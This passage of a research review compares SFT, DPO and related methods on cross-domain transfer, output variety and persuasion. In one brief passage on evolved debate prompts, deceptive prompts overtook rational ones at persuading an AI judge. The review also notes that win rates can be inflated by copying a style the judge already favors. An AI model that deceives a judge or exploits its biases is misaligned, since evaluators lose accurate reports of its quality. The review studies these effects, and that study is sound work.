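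The value of b is usually 2, which gives the gain in new domains four times the weight of the other gain. The formula is a weighted harmonic mean, so a small gain in either domain keeps the result low. For the Reddit and news figures, it gives 18.7 for SFT, 24.5 for DPO without SFT and 42.7 for both stages. The formula isn't suited to negative gains. PPO gets −3.6 despite having the highest news score in the table, because its Reddit score fell slightly below the untuned model's.

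Chen and colleagues used the measure to compare SFT and DPO on models that answer questions about images. They trained both on the same chosen responses in one answer format, then tested them on a different format. SFT learned the training format fastest but did poorly on the new one. DPO learned more slowly and transferred better, and DPO with an added SFT loss did best. But changing the answer format is a much smaller step than changing the genre, and the task tested reasoning rather than persuasive or coherent writing.

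### How the SFT stage affects transfer

In the summary experiment, the SFT stage before DPO mattered far more on news than on Reddit. Leaving it out lowered Llama's result by 4.7 points on Reddit and 19.8 on news. KTO also did better on news with the SFT stage, at 51.1% compared with 41.0% without it. ORPO did worse with it, at 35.3% compared with 47.6%. ORPO already includes the SFT loss, so it needs a separate stage less, but this doesn't explain why adding one would lower its result.

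Karouzos and colleagues also varied the texts used for SFT. The table gives the win rates on news. DPO used only Reddit pairs in the first three rows. In the last row, both SFT and DPO used news summaries written by a larger model.

| Texts used for SFT | Llama, SFT | Llama, SFT then DPO | Olmo, SFT | Olmo, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 36.1% | 58.1% | 39.0% | 41.7% |
| Reddit and news | 57.3% | 68.5% | 40.4% | 66.9% |
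| News | 54.9% | 56.8% | 38.2% | 60.4% |
| Larger model's news summaries | 83.4% | 78.5% | 70.5% | 72.3% |

For Llama, adding human news summaries to SFT helped about as much as adding DPO on Reddit pairs, and doing both gave 68.5%. The model therefore learned something about summaries from the Reddit comparisons that it didn't learn from the news examples. This is useful for anyone who has plenty of texts in a new genre but no preference judgments about them.

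DPO on Reddit pairs improved Llama very little after SFT on news alone. When Karouzos and colleagues added a round of Reddit SFT between the two stages, the win rate rose from 56.8% to 65.6% on news and from 67.8% to 91.9% on Reddit. They suggest that the extra round prepared the model for the kind of text in the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues had similarly recommended a reference model that could plausibly have generated the texts it learns from.

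But Olmo showed the opposite pattern. DPO raised its win rate on Reddit from 39.6% to 91.0% after SFT on news, but lowered it from 43.1% to 40.7% after SFT on Reddit, which should have been the better preparation. The Reddit-trained model had a gap of −1.0 because DPO had produced no improvement that could transfer, so the gap is not evidence of perfect transfer.

Some of these runs may have failed. Llama's win rate on news was 56.4% after SFT on news and then Reddit, but only 35.2% after SFT on Reddit and then news. The last stage of training usually has the most influence, yet the second figure is almost the same as for SFT on Reddit alone, as if the news stage had no effect. The paper also gives two different Reddit win rates for one PPO model, 71.87% in the table and 31.87% in the text. The results have no margins of error, so patterns that hold across several methods are more reliable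 than any single figure.

### Learning from a larger model's summaries

The highest news scores came from pseudo-labelling, in which a larger model supplies the training examples for the new domain. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote three summaries of each news article. SFT trained the smaller models to imitate these summaries. DPO then used them as the chosen texts and the human summaries as the rejected ones.

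SFT did better than DPO for Llama but slightly worse for Olmo. KTO and ORPO came within about a point of SFT for Llama, at 83.0% and 82.4%. The choice of method mattered much less than the source of the summaries. DPO probably had little left to improve, because a model that already imitates the larger one will seldom write like the human summaries that DPO trains it to avoid. Training against such unlikely texts can also cause squeezing, which might explain why DPO lowered Llama's score. Karouzos and colleagues didn't track the probabilities, so this is only a guess.

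Training on more examples made little difference. The full set of the larger model's summaries covered 287,000 articles. With a tenth of that set, SFT had a win rate of 83.7% on news, compared with 83.4% with the full set, and DPO had a win rate of 77.1%, compared with 78.5%.

These win rates probably exaggerate how much the summaries improved. In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-5-nano chose the larger model's news summaries over the human ones 96.5% of the time, so a model could score highly just by copying a style that the judge already favored. By contrast, a model that imitated the human summaries perfectly would win only about half of its comparisons with them, and the model fine-tuned on those summaries won 54.9%. No people judged the summaries, so it is unclear whether readers would agree with GPT-5-nano's choices.

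Llama also did well on Reddit after SFT on the larger model's news summaries, winning 95.7% of its comparisons. It won 89.9% after SFT and DPO on Reddit itself. The paper reports a gap of 12.3 points for the news-trained model because it always subtracts the news score from the Reddit score. The gap should be −12.3, since this model scored higher on the domain it hadn't trained on. Either the skill transferred unusually well, or the Reddit summaries were easier to beat and the judge favored the larger model's style in both domains.

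### Engineering answers to cooking questions

In a second test, Karouzos and colleagues trained models on answers from AskEngineers, a Reddit forum, and tested them on questions from AskCulinary, a cooking forum. Win rates differed little between the two forums, and they concluded that helpfulness transfers well.

However, training had barely improved the models to begin with. Untuned Llama won 61.4% of its comparisons on cooking questions, compared with 60.1% after SFT on engineering answers and 61.5% after SFT followed by DPO. On engineering questions, SFT raised the win rate from 54.6% to 60.7%, and adding DPO did not change it. A small gap is expected when there is almost no gain to carry over. Only training on the larger model's answers clearly improved Llama's win rate on cooking, to 76.0% with SFT and 75.5% with DPO.

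The scores also did not reflect a change of tone. One question was why cooks put chopped vegetables under a roasting turkey. After SFT and DPO on engineering answers, Llama's answer described how the vegetables keep juices and fat from smoking and catching fire. After SFT on both forums and the same DPO stage, its answer was about stock and gravy. The AI judge counted both kinds of answer as helpful, but a cook might not find them equally convincing.

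Three volunteers also judged 60 pairs of answers from each forum. Each agreed with GPT-5-nano between 62% and 80% of the time, about as often as the volunteers agreed with one another. GPT-5-nano was therefore a reasonable substitute for these volunteers. However, they were not required to know about cooking or engineering, and they might also have missed the wrong tone.

### Loss of variety

A model can do well in a new domain by writing nearly the same thing every time. To check for this, Karouzos and colleagues had Llama write 16 summaries of each of 500 news articles. They measured variety in three ways. The first counts distinct sequences of one to five words, adjusted for length. The second uses a separate network to turn each summary into a vector that represents its meaning, then measures how far the vectors point in different directions:

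$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{120} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

Here e_i is the vector for summary i, and 120 is the number of pairs among 16 summaries. D is close to zero if all the summaries mean the same thing. The third measure uses a classifier to check whether pairs of summaries contradict or support each other. The table gives D, the variety of meaning. For each row, the preference methods used the same data as in the previous table.

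| Texts used for SFT | SFT only | DPO | KTO | ORPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Reddit and news | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| News | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Larger model's news summaries | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

DPO roughly halved variety after SFT on Reddit. KTO kept most of it, but the study lists a learning rate for KTO that is less than a tenth of DPO's, so KTO may have kept more variety because it changed the model less. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning preserves variety better than DPO. This holds for GRPO in every row of the results, but PPO had the lowest variety score of any method after SFT on Reddit.

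The choice of SFT texts mattered at least as much as the preference method. Adding news to the Reddit examples lowered variety from 0.46 to 0.31 without any preference training, and imitating the larger model lowered it to 0.07. After SFT and DPO on the larger model's texts, Llama's summaries of articles about food trends, Greek islands and the rules of football all began "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argues or recommends. Researchers call this kind of repetition mode collapse. The scores in the table can't detect it because they only compare summaries of the same article.

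Low variety may be harmless or even desirable in news summaries, since two accurate summaries of the same article should say much the same thing. Some of the variety after SFT on Reddit probably came from mistakes. Variety matters more for persuasion because different arguments persuade different readers. Low variety also leaves less to choose from when a method picks the best of several drafts. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected this was why their reward model helped the strongest commercial models so little.

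The same researchers later found that DPO's effect on variety depends on the training before it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), they measured variety after each training stage of Olmo 3 on 15 tasks. One version went through SFT on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two AI models. It lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning during SFT and only another 4 points during DPO. A second version had further SFT on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the variety and reduced the loss to 38%. DPO then removed another 23 points. After a final stage of reinforcement learning, both versions had a little over a third of the original variety. Measuring only the DPO stage could therefore make it look nearly harmless or quite damaging, depending on the version.

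The loss of variety is easiest to see in stories. On creative writing prompts, the variety score fell from 0.54 for the base model to about 0.20 for both finished versions, although an AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The first version's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, so its stories were similar but used different words. A win rate doesn't measure this similarity because the judge sees only one story from each model at a time.

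Some of the lost variety came from incorrect answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. This calculation cannot be done for stories or arguments, which have no list of correct answers.

### Whether SFT transfers worse

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with SFT on summarization and instruction following. RLHF did better than SFT on unfamiliar inputs, especially those furthest from the training data, but its outputs were significantly less varied. The study did not test DPO, so its results only suggest how DPO might behave.

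Janiak, Moska and colleagues extended this work to DPO in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2026). They trained the 2023 model LLaMA-7B on general instructions and safety examples, then tested it on other collections of instructions and on Reddit summaries. All the methods produced about equally accurate and complete answers to familiar kinds of prompts. On unfamiliar kinds, DPO and KTO did best and SFT did worst. But the preference methods started from the SFT model and used additional training data, so the extra data may explain some of their advantage. A Llama model judged the responses, and people agreed with 77.6% of its verdicts on accuracy.

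SFT may transfer poorly more because of its training examples than because of its loss. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this with two games, including Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. They used SFT to teach models to play with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", and tested them with instructions changed so that, for example, 1 meant up and 2 meant down. During training, success on the changed version usually rose briefly and then fell to nearly zero.

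Lin and colleagues suspected that the models had learned to ignore the instructions because the instructions never changed during training. They tested this with a fake version of the game that told the models to use numbers but accepted only the old words. The models did almost as well as on the original game, so they could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the new instructions.

Lin and colleagues solved this problem by varying the prompts. For each example, they replaced the four commands with random words and explained in the prompt what those words meant. SFT then transferred well to new commands, and performance on the original game changed little. Transfer to harder puzzles required examples that included the reasoning behind each move. With both changes, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on these games.

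Collections of persuasive text often have the same weakness. If every prompt asks for a short argument on a political claim, a model can learn to write one even when the user wants a speech or a letter. Varying the requested form, audience and length might prevent this. But Lin and colleagues didn't test DPO, and they caution that their findings may not apply to open-ended or creative writing. Game commands also have exact meanings, whereas a model has to infer how a letter to a grieving friend should differ from an editorial.

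### Debate prompts evolved to persuade

Training a model to persuade might help it handle new questions better than training it for accuracy. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* by changing the debaters' instructions. They did not change the models' weights, so the experiment involved neither SFT nor DPO.

Reedi and colleagues started with 35 prompts, five for each of seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Models using these prompts debated questions about stories that an AI judge hadn't read. After each tournament, the researchers discarded the lower-ranked half of the prompts in each style and had a language model write variations on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations. In one version, winning debates raised a prompt's ranking, whether or not the debater was defending the right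 answer. In the other, both prompts in a pair rose when the judge reached the right answer.

The experiment was repeated with models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and with sets of 3 to 100 questions. The gap between training and test performance was up to 13.94% smaller for prompts evolved for persuasion than for prompts evolved for truth. On the test questions, the prompts evolved for persuasion led the judge to the right answer at least as often.

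The smaller gap is weak evidence of better reasoning, because selection alone could produce it. Suppose the judge answers correctly 70% of the time with every prompt. With ten training questions, about 15% of the prompts would get at least nine right by luck. Selecting for truth would pick those prompts, giving a training accuracy of at least 90% and a test accuracy of 70%. Selecting for won debates favors lucky accuracy scores less directly, so the gap would be smaller even if the prompts were no better. The test accuracy is stronger evidence, since prompts evolved without the right answers did as well as prompts evolved with them.

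Even this transfer was between similar settings, since the test questions came from the same reading comprehension dataset and an AI judge again decided the debates. In the published example of a full run, which used the smallest model and 100 questions, deceptive prompts overtook rational ones in the last two generations. A judge harder to deceive might have favoured different prompts.

### Persuading people in a new domain

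None of these transfer experiments measured whether people changed their opinions. The experiments on political persuasion partly address that question. In the study by Dalmiere and colleagues, the benefit of SFT extended to new topics, but the training and test texts were both written arguments, so we can infer little about other genres.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained and tested their reward model on the same kind of political conversation, so its advantage over SFT might shrink in a conversation about health. The charity experiment in the later study shows that an AI model can be persuasive about more than political opinions. But that model, Claude Opus 4.6, had no special persuasion training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gains from SFT or preference training would extend as far.
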